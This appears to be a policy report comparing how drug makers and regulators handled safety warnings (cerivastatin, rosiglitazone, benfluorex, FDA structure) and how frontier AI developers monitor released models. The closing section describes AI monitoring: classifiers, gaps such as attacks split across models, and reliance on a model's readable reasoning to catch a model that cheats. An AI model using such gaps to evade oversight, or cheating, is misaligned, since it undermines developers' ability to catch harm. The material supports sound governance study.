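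What the FDA knew is less clear. The 30 American states that later took action against Bayer alleged that the company had told the agency about the muscle problems but hadn't adequately warned doctors or patients, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General Announces 30-State Settlement with Bayer Corporation* (2007). Both accounts could be true, because Bayer's scientists were analysing the FDA's own database. The agency therefore had the reports but may not have had Bayer's comparison. The FDA could also have made that comparison itself. Its scientists published a similar one in 2002, after Bayer had withdrawn the drug. They counted 31 deaths from rhabdomyolysis among American cerivastatin users and 42 among users of all other statins, which doctors had prescribed 48 times as often.

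#### Withdrawal and Bayer's defence

Bayer stopped selling cerivastatin in the United States on 8 August 2001, more than three years after the first cluster of reports. Its lawyer, Joseph Piorkowski, wrote in *JAMA* that Bayer had "complied with its disclosure obligations" and that the article criticizing the company presented one side of a lawsuit. In a second article that Bayer submitted, the epidemiologist Brian Strom argued that doctors' reports are too patchy to compare drugs reliably and that Bayer acted promptly once rigorous studies were available. Science News' *Dangerous Practices* reports that Strom called the case "a clear example of how the system should work".

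Strom, who had been an expert for the defence, is right that such comparisons often mislead. New drugs attract more reports than old ones, as happened with dabigatran. But this bias is more likely to double or triple a rate than to multiply it by 20. Patients had five other statins to choose from, so suspending sales while someone checked would have done them little harm. Even Strom conceded that asking companies to monitor their own drugs creates a conflict of interest.

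Juries judged Bayer less harshly than researchers did. In March 2003 a jury in Corpus Christi, Texas, cleared the company in a $560 million lawsuit, the first of about 8,000 to reach trial, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Jury finds Bayer Corp. not liable in $560 million suit* (2003). The documents Psaty and colleagues used came from this trial. A second jury, in Mississippi, also sided with Bayer. The company had still paid $1.13 billion to settle nearly 3,000 cases by May 2005, according to PharmaTimes' *Bayer sees $1.1bn in Baycol payouts* (2005), but it did not admit liability.

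The states' action ended with the Dallas County District Court's *Final Judgment and Agreed Permanent Injunction* (2007) and similar orders elsewhere. Bayer paid $8 million, denied wrongdoing and agreed to register its clinical trials and post summaries of the results. The judgment states that it isn't a finding of liability.

#### Would different rules have helped?

A duty to post trial results would have exposed the 1.6 mg trial but not the analysis of March 2000, because the judgment covers studies that assign people to treatments, not a company's calculations from side effect reports. Requiring companies to send such calculations to the regulator would close that gap.

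Ordering a study of gemfibrozil in the summer of 1998 would probably have done the most good, since the experiment was cheap and quick. Independence from sales seems less relevant, because Bayer's scientists did good work and wrote down an unwelcome conclusion, and the problems began when someone had to act on it. The drug's developers also had a stake, because they needed a higher dose to compete. Psaty and colleagues suspect that the "emotional investment" of people who develop a drug, as well as the money, can affect a company's judgement.

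### Rosiglitazone

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) launched rosiglitazone, a pill that lowers blood sugar, as Avandia in 1999. That year John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, warned that the drug might harm the heart, and he wrote to the FDA about it in 2000.

GSK later pooled 42 of its own trials and gave the FDA the analysis in August 2006. Patients on rosiglitazone had about 30% more heart problems caused by poor blood supply (hazard ratio 1.31, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.70). Both the company and the regulator therefore had evidence of the risk, but the FDA didn't issue a public safety alert until May 2007, when two outsiders published their own analysis.

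Two outsiders, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who had helped write the 2001 warning about rofecoxib, and the statistician Kathy Wolski, combined the results of 42 trials of rosiglitazone in a meta-analysis covering nearly 28,000 patients. They counted 86 heart attacks among people taking the drug and 72 in the smaller comparison groups. The odds ratio was 1.43, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98. For deaths from cardiovascular causes, the ratio was 1.64, but the interval ran from 0.98 to 2.74, so chance could explain the difference.

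They could do this only because GSK had put its trial results online. It had agreed to do so in 2004 to settle a New York lawsuit about a different drug, the antidepressant paroxetine.

The result was alarming but fragile. Most of the trials were short and weren't designed to count heart attacks, and a difference of a few events would have made the finding statistically insignificant. Nissen and Wolski listed several of these limits themselves.

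#### Allegations and a guilty plea

In February 2010 the US Senate Finance Committee released a staff report alleging that GSK had known of the possible heart risk for years, played it down and pressured doctors who criticised the drug, including Buse. GSK rejected these conclusions. The report drew on company documents, but no court tested its allegations. That September European regulators recommended suspending the drug, and the FDA limited it to patients who couldn't control their diabetes in other ways.

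In 2012, GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report certain safety data on rosiglitazone to the FDA between 2001 and 2007, including data from studies it had begun because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. This was one of three criminal charges in a $3 billion settlement that mostly concerned other drugs. The settlement also resolved civil claims that GSK had misrepresented rosiglitazone's safety, which remain allegations.

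#### The signal weakens

European regulators asked GSK for a long-term heart study when they approved rosiglitazone in 2000. The study, RECORD, followed 4,447 patients, and its investigators reported in 2009 that the drug didn't increase deaths or hospital stays from cardiovascular causes overall. But patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. An FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through the case files and found heart problems that he thought the investigators had wrongly left out.

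The FDA made GSK pay for an independent re-examination, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out without knowing which drug each patient had taken. Duke's team counted 68 heart attacks with rosiglitazone and 60 without it, close to the original result. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift the main restrictions on the drug.

This doesn't prove that Nissen and Wolski were wrong. Duke's hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.13, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.59. That result is consistent with a drug that has no effect on heart attacks, and also with one that increases them by 43%. Nobody disputes that rosiglitazone makes heart failure more likely. In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed GSK's patient-level records and found a 33% higher risk of a combined outcome that included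 heart failure, but no clear increase in heart attacks alone.

The FDA's restrictions may therefore have been stricter than the heart attack evidence justified, although doctors could prescribe a similar drug, pioglitazone, instead. If a safety officer had halted sales in 2007, people might have praised the decision in 2010 but thought it hasty in 2013.

Disclosure clearly changed this case, because the posted results brought the argument into the open. Compulsory studies had more mixed success. RECORD took nine years, and its design was open to criticism. The FDA later used its new powers to require another trial, TIDE, comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, then stopped it in 2010 as concern about rosiglitazone grew. TIDE might have answered the question, but by then it was hard to justify giving people the drug to find out. Regulators need to order such trials early. Separating safety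 monitoring from sales might have made GSK quicker to warn doctors, but the FDA was slow too, even though it had no drugs to sell.

### Benfluorex

Servier sold benfluorex in France from 1976 as Mediator. It was officially for overweight people with diabetes, but many doctors prescribed it just for weight loss. The body turns both benfluorex and the diet drug fenfluramine into norfenfluramine. Fenfluramine left the market in 1997 because it damaged heart valves, so Servier and its regulators had a strong chemical reason to suspect benfluorex before anyone linked a patient's valve disease to it.

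In 1999 a cardiologist in Marseille, Georges Chiche, reported such a patient, who had valve disease, to the French monitoring system. A case of pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in the lungs, became known the same year. The French regulator discussed the drug repeatedly and left it on sale. Servier meanwhile stopped selling it in Switzerland, Spain and Italy, citing commercial reasons. Companies also gave commercial reasons for most of the European withdrawals described earlier, but a drug withdrawn on those grounds can evidently have a serious safety problem.

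#### Irène Frachon

Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, began to suspect benfluorex in 2007 and searched her hospital's records. In a study published in 2010, she and her colleagues compared 27 patients who had unexplained leaks in a heart valve with 54 similar patients whose leaks had a known cause. Nineteen of the 27 patients with unexplained leaks had taken the drug, compared with three of the 54 others. The odds of having taken it were about 40 times as high among the unexplained cases.

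Because one hospital's records can be unrepresentative, the French national health insurer checked its own data on more than a million people with diabetes. Benfluorex users were about three times as likely as the others to be hospitalized with leaking heart valves. In a trial by Servier, about 27% of patients on benfluorex developed new valve abnormalities, compared with 11% on pioglitazone. The regulator suspended the drug in November 2009, more than ten years after Chiche's report. About five million people had taken it since 1976, and Fournier and Zureik estimated in 2012 that it had caused around 1,300 deaths from valve disease.

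#### The judgments

The main findings in this case come from criminal courts. In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception, and of manslaughter and injury through negligence, but acquitted it of fraud. The court fined the company about €2.7 million. It also fined the French medicines regulator €303,000 for negligently leaving the drug on sale, and the regulator didn't appeal.

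Servier and the prosecutors appealed. In December 2023 the Paris appeal court upheld the main convictions and added convictions for fraud and for improperly obtaining the drug's authorisation. It raised the fine to about €9.2 million and ordered Servier to repay more than €415 million to health insurers. Servier, which denied deliberately misleading anyone, said it would appeal to France's highest court.

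Making the safety team independent of sales would probably have achieved little at Servier, because the courts found that the company's deception began with how it presented benfluorex to regulators. The French regulator had the power to suspend the drug in 1999 but chose not to. Early access to data would have helped much more. Frachon needed hospital records and the insurer needed its claims database, and neither source depended on Servier's cooperation. Somebody could have done the insurer's study several years earlier.

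### Comparing the causes

Each delay in the table runs from the first substantial warning described above, and the rosiglitazone delay runs from GSK's own pooled analysis. Counting from Buse's earlier warning would more than double the rosiglitazone delay.

| Drug | Warning | Who had it | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | VIGOR, March 2000 | Merck, the FDA and soon the public | Withdrawal, September 2004 | 4½ years |
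| Cerivastatin | Seven reports, May 1998 | Bayer, and the FDA through its database | Withdrawal, August 2001 | Just over 3 years |
| Rosiglitazone | GSK's pooled analysis, August 2006 | GSK and the FDA | Restrictions, September 2010 | About 4 years |
| Benfluorex | First valve case, 1999 | The French monitoring system | Suspension, November 2009 | More than 10 years |

At Roche, thousands of reports sat unassessed, but in these four cases people assessed the evidence, or had a good opportunity to, and the delay came afterwards. The companies' financial stake can't fully explain the delay, because regulators often held much of the same evidence and also waited. A regulator that withdraws a useful drug by mistake harms patients and takes the blame for it. Waiting for better evidence feels safer, particularly when only the company can produce that evidence quickly.

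A case from the same years shows that faster action was possible. Between September 1998 and July 1999, American authorities received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, in babies who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. According to Psaty and colleagues, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, then looked at groups of children with more complete records and recommended postponing use of the vaccine. The manufacturer stopped selling it, and a large CDC study later confirmed the risk. The CDC had neither developed nor sold the vaccine, and it could get better data without asking the manufacturer. Its decision was also easier than the FDA's on rofecoxib, because the blockage was rare and distinctive, whereas heart attacks are common in older people whether or not they take the drug.

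These four cases can't show how often companies mishandle warnings. They are well documented because thousands of people sued, or because prosecutors and politicians investigated. When a company pulls a drug after seven reports, there is no scandal to study, and the company may never learn whether pulling the drug was the right decision.

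## Should a regulator's safety monitors be separate from the staff who approve drugs?

Regulators were sometimes as slow as drug companies to act on warnings, even though they had no drugs to sell. One possible reason is that the officials who decide whether to restrict a drug often approved it themselves, so acting on a warning can mean admitting a mistake.

After Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, two US senators proposed moving the FDA's safety staff into a separate centre that could overrule the officials who approved drugs. The Institute of Medicine wanted to keep both groups together and give them joint authority. Congress never created the centre, so nobody knows whether it would have acted faster. The evidence that the existing safety office had too little power is much stronger.

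### Graham's testimony

Both groups worked in the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. The Office of New Drugs approved drugs and also decided what to do if problems appeared later. The Office of Drug Safety studied those problems, but it had to persuade the Office of New Drugs to act on them.

David Graham, a senior scientist in the safety office, told the Senate Finance Committee seven weeks after the withdrawal that this arrangement was "an inherent conflict of interest" (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). He said that the team that had approved a drug treated it as "its own child" and usually reacted to bad news with denial.

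Graham's main example was his study of rofecoxib with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. The study linked high doses to heart attacks, and in August 2004 he planned to tell a conference that doctors shouldn't prescribe them. Graham said that managers pressured him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him presenting the study. According to his testimony, the director of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that he change the conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning.

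Sandra Kweder, the deputy director of that office, gave the FDA's side at the same hearing. In *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (Kweder, 2004), she said that colleagues had raised reasonable questions about the study's design and statistics. The label already advised against taking the high dose for more than five days, and the colleagues doubted that the data justified telling doctors never to use it. She said that Graham then revised his conclusions voluntarily.

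In both accounts, colleagues objected and Graham changed his conclusions, but the accounts differ on whether he had a real choice. If Graham described the email accurately, it is the most troubling part of the story, because the FDA's plans for a warning label aren't evidence about whether a drug causes heart attacks. Merck withdrew the drug a few weeks later because of its own trial, so the withdrawal doesn't settle the dispute over Graham's study.

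Kweder credited the withdrawal to the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". She also said Merck's long-term trials had safety monitoring committees. But Merck had told the FDA in 2001 that one of its dementia trials had none, so Kweder was either mistaken or referring only to later trials.

#### Delay and the standard of proof

Graham had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs during his career, and ten of them had left the market by the time he testified. The FDA therefore seems to have eventually agreed with him fairly often, and the problem was more often delay than refusal. One of the ten was Rezulin, a diabetes drug that could destroy the liver. It left the British market in December 1997 and the American market in March 2000. But Britain's regulator also both approved and monitored drugs, so the FDA's office structure can't fully explain why the American withdrawal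 came later.

Another of Graham's complaints would also apply to a separate safety centre. He said FDA reviewers wanted 95% certainty that a drug was dangerous before acting, the same standard they used to judge whether it worked. That standard keeps useless drugs off the market, but applying it to harms leaves dangerous ones on sale. Graham compared this to leaving your umbrella at home unless the chance of rain is at least 95%.

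The comparison isn't quite right statistically, because a result that just misses the 95% confidence level doesn't mean there is a 94% chance that the drug is harmful. But Graham was right that the rule puts the burden of proof on the people raising the alarm. A reviewer applying it could dismiss Nissen and Wolski's estimate for cardiovascular deaths on rosiglitazone, which narrowly missed that level. Separating safety reviewers from the staff who approve drugs wouldn't change the rule.

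### What the Institute of Medicine found

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine to study its safety system, and Graham told the senators not to expect anything meaningful from it. The study was more critical than he predicted. The committee and its staff spoke confidentially with more than 30 FDA employees and several former ones. The Institute's chapter on these findings, *A Culture of Safety* (2007), describes a drug centre "in urgent need of great change".

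The safety office had almost no formal authority. Its staff advised the teams reviewing new drugs but didn't belong to them, and on their own could decide only whether to excuse a company from certain reporting rules. Managers held meetings about the safety staff's work without them. Government auditors had heard that questions from the safety office disappeared into a "black hole". The office had also changed leaders eight times and been reorganised four times in ten years.

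Congress had helped to create the inequality that senators were now complaining about by limiting how the FDA could spend the fees it collected from drug companies. Those fees paid for about half of the centre's work, but from 1992 to 2002 the law didn't allow the FDA to spend them on monitoring drugs after approval. After that, it could spend about 5% of them on monitoring, and only for recently approved drugs.

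The two offices also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The doctors who reviewed new drugs mostly worked with randomised trials and often considered other studies "soft". Safety staff worked with case reports and health records, and knew less about trials. So the two offices could have disagreed about a drug even if neither had anything to defend.

In a 2003 government survey of 401 reviewers, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. Most of them worked in the Office of New Drugs. A separate safety centre wouldn't have protected them from their managers, although it might have caught some of the resulting mistakes.

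The Institute's evidence has limits. The head of the drug centre had invited all staff to contact the Institute, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. The committee also studied how the offices treated each other, not whether better relations led to faster warnings. Still, government auditors had independently found many of the same problems, so those problems were probably real.

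### A separate centre or shared authority

Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Dodd introduced a drug safety bill in April 2005. Their press release, *Grassley, Dodd Expand Effort to Improve Drug Safety System* (U.S. Senate, 2005), explains that companies could negotiate over a safety problem with the same officials who had approved the drug. The senators wanted a new centre inside the FDA, with $500 million over five years, to deal with companies on safety problems instead.

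The U.S. Senate's *Food and Drug Administration Safety Act of 2005* would have let the new centre's director order studies, change labels, restrict sales and withdraw a drug's approval. The director would have reported directly to the head of the FDA. Companies that disobeyed an order would have paid $250,000 for the first 30 days, with the fine doubling every 30 days after that, up to $2 million. Merck's rofecoxib earned about $200 million a month, so the company could easily have afforded the fines, but not a withdrawal.

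Steven Galson, then the acting head of the drug centre, defended the existing structure in *Statement of Steven Galson, M.D., M.P.H* (Galson, 2005). He pointed out that companies often test a drug for new uses while it is already on sale. The Office of New Drugs then reviews those trials while the safety office studies reports from existing patients, and each office needs the other's findings. He also cited an April 2005 memo, signed by leaders from both sides, on drugs related to rofecoxib. The FDA had just asked Pfizer to withdraw one of these drugs, Bextra. This shows that the two sides could agree on a withdrawal, although Congress was watching closely at the time.

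The Institute of Medicine also opposed splitting the centre, mainly because reviewers spend years learning about a drug before approval, and a separate safety centre could lose that knowledge. Suppose a reviewer remembers that four people in a trial had slightly abnormal liver tests, which seemed unimportant then. If reports of liver failure arrive two years later, that memory could be the most useful information the regulator has.

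The Institute recommended putting a safety officer on every team that reviewed a new drug, and giving both offices joint authority over safety action after approval. It also hoped safety staff would learn more about a drug's benefits, since some people thought these staff were too cautious. This was a reasonable concern. If a separate safety centre got blamed for every harm it missed but got no credit for patients a drug had helped, it could easily become too quick to restrict drugs.

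Grassley and Dodd had partly anticipated these objections. Their bill required the safety director to consult the approving centre and consider benefits and alternatives before acting, and to publish the position of everyone consulted about a withdrawal. But the safety office's own experience shows that consultation can have little effect when one side doesn't have to listen. The approvers had ignored the safety office, and the new centre might have treated the approvers the same way.

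If the two offices have joint authority and must agree before the FDA restricts a drug, the office that approved it can still block the restriction. Someone above them has to settle disputes quickly. When the Institute's committee reported, the FDA had recently set up procedures for resolving scientific disagreements, but nobody had yet used the one for staff.

### What changed at the FDA

The FDA made the two offices formally equal on 15 May 2006, a few months before the Institute of Medicine published its report. *Moving Target* (Institute of Medicine, 2007), which describes changes during the study, explains that the safety office became the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology and began reporting directly to the centre's leadership. The Institute's committee doubted that this would be enough, because earlier reorganisations had barely changed the relationship between the offices.

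The FDA said it largely agreed with the Institute, but it didn't immediately adopt joint authority. Its official response, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), announced two pilot projects to test ways of involving safety staff in reviewing new drugs and in decisions after approval. The senators reintroduced their bill in January 2007, with other sponsors, and again proposed a separate centre.

Congress instead passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in September 2007. The Act let the FDA require safety studies after approval, order label changes, demand plans for managing a drug's risks, and fine companies that didn't comply. Before then, the FDA usually had to negotiate label changes. It received the results of the first worrying trial of rofecoxib in 2000, but the label didn't change until April 2002. A fully independent safety office without the power to order label changes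 would have had to negotiate too.

The FDA used its new powers soon after they took effect on 25 March 2008. *Changing the Future of Drug Safety* (2009), an FDA progress report to Congress, lists 29 drugs approved with compulsory safety studies during the rest of that year. The agency also approved 25 plans for managing risks, four of which restricted how a drug could be distributed, and ordered label changes for eight classes of drugs and three individual drugs. These totals show that the powers were useful, but they don't measure how many patients were protected.

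The two offices also worked together more closely. The law required them to consult each other on the new risk plans, and teams from both offices reviewed each significant safety problem. They held 82 joint safety meetings in 2008, an average of only about five for each of the 17 divisions in the Office of New Drugs.

The FDA wanted the best-qualified experts to have "an equal voice in regulatory decisions". But it said in a footnote to the same report that the Office of New Drugs kept the final decision and signature on the drug applications it handled. So the approvers still had more formal power, though they had to listen to the safety office more often.

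A later agreement between the offices gave safety staff more influence over risk plans and withdrawals, according to RPM Report's *Separate But Equal*. The publication described the agreement as largely putting existing practice in writing, though some companies worried that it would make approval harder.

It's hard to say how much any one of these changes helped, because the FDA gained new powers and more money for safety at about the same time as it changed its internal structure. Congress also rejected the separate centre, so there is nothing to compare the shared arrangement with.

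### The EU's two committees

The EU separated the two jobs further in 2012, when it created its safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee. The older Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, or CHMP, assesses new drugs that companies want to sell throughout the EU and recommends whether to approve them.

The safety committee is less powerful than the American senators' proposed centre would have been. If it recommends suspending a drug that the EU approved centrally, the recommendation goes to the CHMP, the committee that recommended approving the drug. The CHMP then gives its own opinion. It can defend the drug, but it must explain its scientific reasons if it disagrees with the safety committee. The European Commission then makes the legally binding decision.

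This happened with strontium ranelate, a Servier osteoporosis drug that increased the risk of heart attacks. In January 2014 the safety committee recommended suspending it. In February the CHMP recommended keeping it on sale, with tighter restrictions, for patients who couldn't take other treatments. The CHMP may have been reluctant to abandon a drug it had supported, or it may have been right that some patients needed it. Outsiders could at least see that the two committees disagreed, whereas the dispute over Graham's study became public largely because he testified.

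| Arrangement | Safety staff's role before approval | Who decides on safety action after approval |
|---|---|---|
| FDA in 2004 | Advise the review team when asked | The Office of New Drugs |
| Grassley and Dodd's bill | Review the application without delaying approval | The director of a separate safety centre, after consulting the approving centre |
| Institute of Medicine's proposal | Belong to every review team | Both offices jointly |
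| FDA at the end of 2008 | Work with reviewers in joint teams | Both offices assess the problem, but the Office of New Drugs signs |
| EU since 2012, centrally approved drugs | Advise on the plan for managing risks | The European Commission, after the safety committee and then the CHMP give their views |

The European arrangement still uses some of the approvers' knowledge, because they have to consider the safety committee's case and national regulators appoint members to both committees. These links also keep the committees from being fully independent of each other. As with the QPPV, the safety committee's effect is hard to isolate because the EU made other changes in 2012.

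### Do deadlines lead to worse approvals?

The conflict of interest matters more if approvers make many mistakes, and some critics thought deadlines were causing them to. The 1992 law that introduced company fees also gave the FDA target times for its reviews. From 1997 the agency had ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one.

There were too few drug withdrawals to settle the question by counting them. The Institute of Medicine cites a government count of 15 between 1985 and 2000. The share of drugs withdrawn rose from 1.56% in 1993–1996 to 5.34% in 1997–2000, but it had been 4.39% in 1985–1988, before the deadlines existed.

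In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined how the deadlines had changed the timing of FDA decisions. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for all the new active ingredients that the agency had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They then compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

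Carpenter said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times as likely as other drugs to leave the market over safety concerns. They were also two to seven times as likely to receive a new boxed warning.

Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA challenged the data and couldn't reproduce the results from its own records. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the drug centre, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times were an unusual group, and some may have been easy cases that reviewers could finish early.

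Carpenter admitted some of the mistakes the FDA had found but said the agency's records also contained errors. In the corrected data, 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter maintained that the study's conclusions were still correct.

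Fifteen percent of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so chance alone could easily produce a figure anywhere between about 9% and 24%, and correcting a handful of approval dates could noticeably change the comparison. Downing and colleagues later found a similar pattern, but some of the same drugs were probably in both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent check.

Neither study can show that haste caused the problems, because harder cases may also take until the deadline. Comparisons of fast and standard reviews have a similar limitation. *Special FDA designations for drug development*, a review of faster routes to approval, cites research in which priority drugs were twice as likely to need later label changes. But priority drugs also tended to bring much larger health gains, so approving them quickly may still have been right.

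If deadlines cause mistakes, a separate safety centre would at best catch them later. The 2005 bill would have let the centre's staff review an application before approval, but explicitly barred that review from delaying the decision. Giving reviewers more time or more colleagues would address the cause more directly.

The deadline studies also don't test whether officials are slow to reverse their own decisions. The rotavirus vaccine is some evidence that they aren't always slow. The CDC recommended postponing its use only months after the agency's advisers had recommended it for routine use.

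A better test would compare drugs whose original reviewers still work at the FDA with drugs whose reviewers have left. Nobody seems to have done this, although staff turnover at the agency has been high enough to make it feasible. The FDA should act faster on warnings after the original reviewers leave if officials protect their own decisions, and more slowly if the reviewers' knowledge of the drug matters more.

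## Who monitors frontier AI models after release, and whom do they answer to?

Frontier AI developers do most of the monitoring of their own models, and the staff who do it generally answer to the executives who decide on releases. Boards can intervene at OpenAI and Anthropic, and new laws make companies report the worst incidents to governments. But none of the main laws gives a safety officer the power to stop a release. A voluntary European code comes closest to a rule on independence. It separates safety oversight from research and product development, whereas the Japanese and German drug rules separate drug safety monitoring from sales.

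### What developers can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can count every answer the model gives, whereas drug regulators had to search insurance records to learn how many people took a medicine. But the company usually can't see what happened after the model answered. A log may show that a model told someone their chest pain was harmless, but not whether that person had a heart attack.

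Other people hold information that a model's developer lacks, according to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The company hosting a model knows which businesses use it, and a business that builds an app on the model knows what its customers do with the app. The people affected know whether they were harmed, but they may not know that AI was involved. If a recruiter's software uses a model to reject job applicants, the developer may see only CVs and scores.

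Logs are also incomplete, because some business customers arrange for developers not to keep their data. By April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards, according to the company's log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic 2026). It presumably wouldn't have commissioned the report if its investigators always had the records they needed.

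#### Automated classifiers

Nobody can read a billion conversations a day, so developers use classifiers, which are AI models that flag suspicious requests and answers. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for such a system. Some classifiers would check conversations as they happened and could block an answer halfway through. Others would review conversations afterwards. A model that needs little computing power would scan them first, and a stronger model would examine anything suspicious.

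The second check is necessary because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose users send a billion requests a day, and one in a million, or 1,000, are for dangerous help. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce 950 correct alerts and about a million false ones. If an equally accurate second model checked every alert, about 900 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones would remain, few enough for people to read. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, and a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other.

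Classifiers also detect only what they were built to detect. A classifier for biological weapons won't flag a new kind of financial fraud, whereas a drug safety coder can at least record an unfamiliar illness under a vague term.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company monitors its models from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) covers it in detail. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or unauthorised copying of the model, and for misbehaviour by the model. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps them catch an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. An attacker who splits the job between two companies' models would be much harder to spot.

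OpenAI monitors most internal and external uses of its frontier models, and all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Some customers' use may therefore go unchecked.

#### Complaints, outside reports and investigations

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists other ways the company may learn of an incident. Users can send support tickets or fill in a form, employees can raise concerns, and regulators or journalists may contact it. Staff can also review activity on other websites.

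Complaints work best for harms that users notice and dislike. A user who believes a model's false claim won't complain, and neither will a criminal it has helped. The victim is often someone other than the user. A hospital whose records were stolen by a hacker using a model, for example, may never learn which model was involved. Regulators and journalists can hear from such victims, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

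Once OpenAI identifies a possible incident, its response teams look for the cause, extent and effects. This is easier if the model leaves a readable record of its reasoning, so OpenAI tests whether it does during training and before release. For example, a model that cheats is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to. Investigators therefore depend partly on text the model produced, a problem drug companies don't have.

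#### Models on other people's machines

Most of these methods fail when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for others to run. The developer can count downloads, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, so the developer can't tell how much the model is used, which it would need to know to calculate rates of harm. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Firms that rent out computers may hold some records, but they have no general duty to share them with the developer.

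Once people have downloaded a model, monitoring depends on public reports and outside research. Even a clear warning may achieve little, because an AI company can't collect every copy the way a drug company can ask pharmacies to return their stock.

### Who runs the monitoring?

OpenAI divides responsibility by type of risk. It says that its "research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026).

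Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for particular risks. The governance framework doesn't specify whom Jain reports to, which is the important question for independence. OpenAI's wording also suggests that the people assessing the risks belong to the research side of the company. That may make them better at the job, but it also puts them close to colleagues whose models they might have to criticise.

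Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The officer puts the policy into practice, makes sure the work has enough resources, checks major contracts, receives reports of violations and interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. The post therefore combines work that Japanese law would divide between a safety manager and the executive who decides on that manager's advice.

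The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. It doesn't assign anyone to monitor everyday problems such as fraud, harassment or bad medical advice, or specify whom the officer reports to. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so the person responsible for checking the models was also one of the people most responsible for building them. None of the drug laws described earlier would clearly forbid this.

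The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lets several internal councils review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. In 2025, the company said that its chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg, led the AGI Safety Council and that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework says the company will update its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough to use) after release, but doesn't name an official who runs the monitoring.

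### Who can delay or withdraw a model?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) describes a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders that recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership normally decides whether to accept those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees its decisions. The company announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until its concerns had been addressed, so the authority to stop a release belongs to board members, not to the staff who read the alerts.

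These arrangements may be changing. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The November document kept the same basic structure, in which the advisory group may review decisions and the board committee oversees them.

OpenAI also has a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no stop function. But the system manages research jobs, not customer products. For released models, the governance framework says that response teams will "mitigate and contain" incidents. It doesn't say who could order a popular model off the market, which might cost the company a lot of money.

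Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer jointly approve its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. They also make the "ultimate determination" about any development or release plans that follow, and the officer's duties include approving relevant release decisions. On paper, this is much more power than a QPPV has. It seems to give the officer a veto, though the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree. The veto would be weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer or whether the chief executive can dismiss them.

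The two can't decide alone if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. This extra approval is sensible because competitive pressure makes "our rivals are doing it too" the most tempting argument. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that Anthropic can also use the reports to signal that the industry's risks are unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

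Google DeepMind's framework leaves the choice to corporate governance bodies, including councils. It doesn't give any one person a veto or specify who would withdraw a model already in use.

### Who tells the board?

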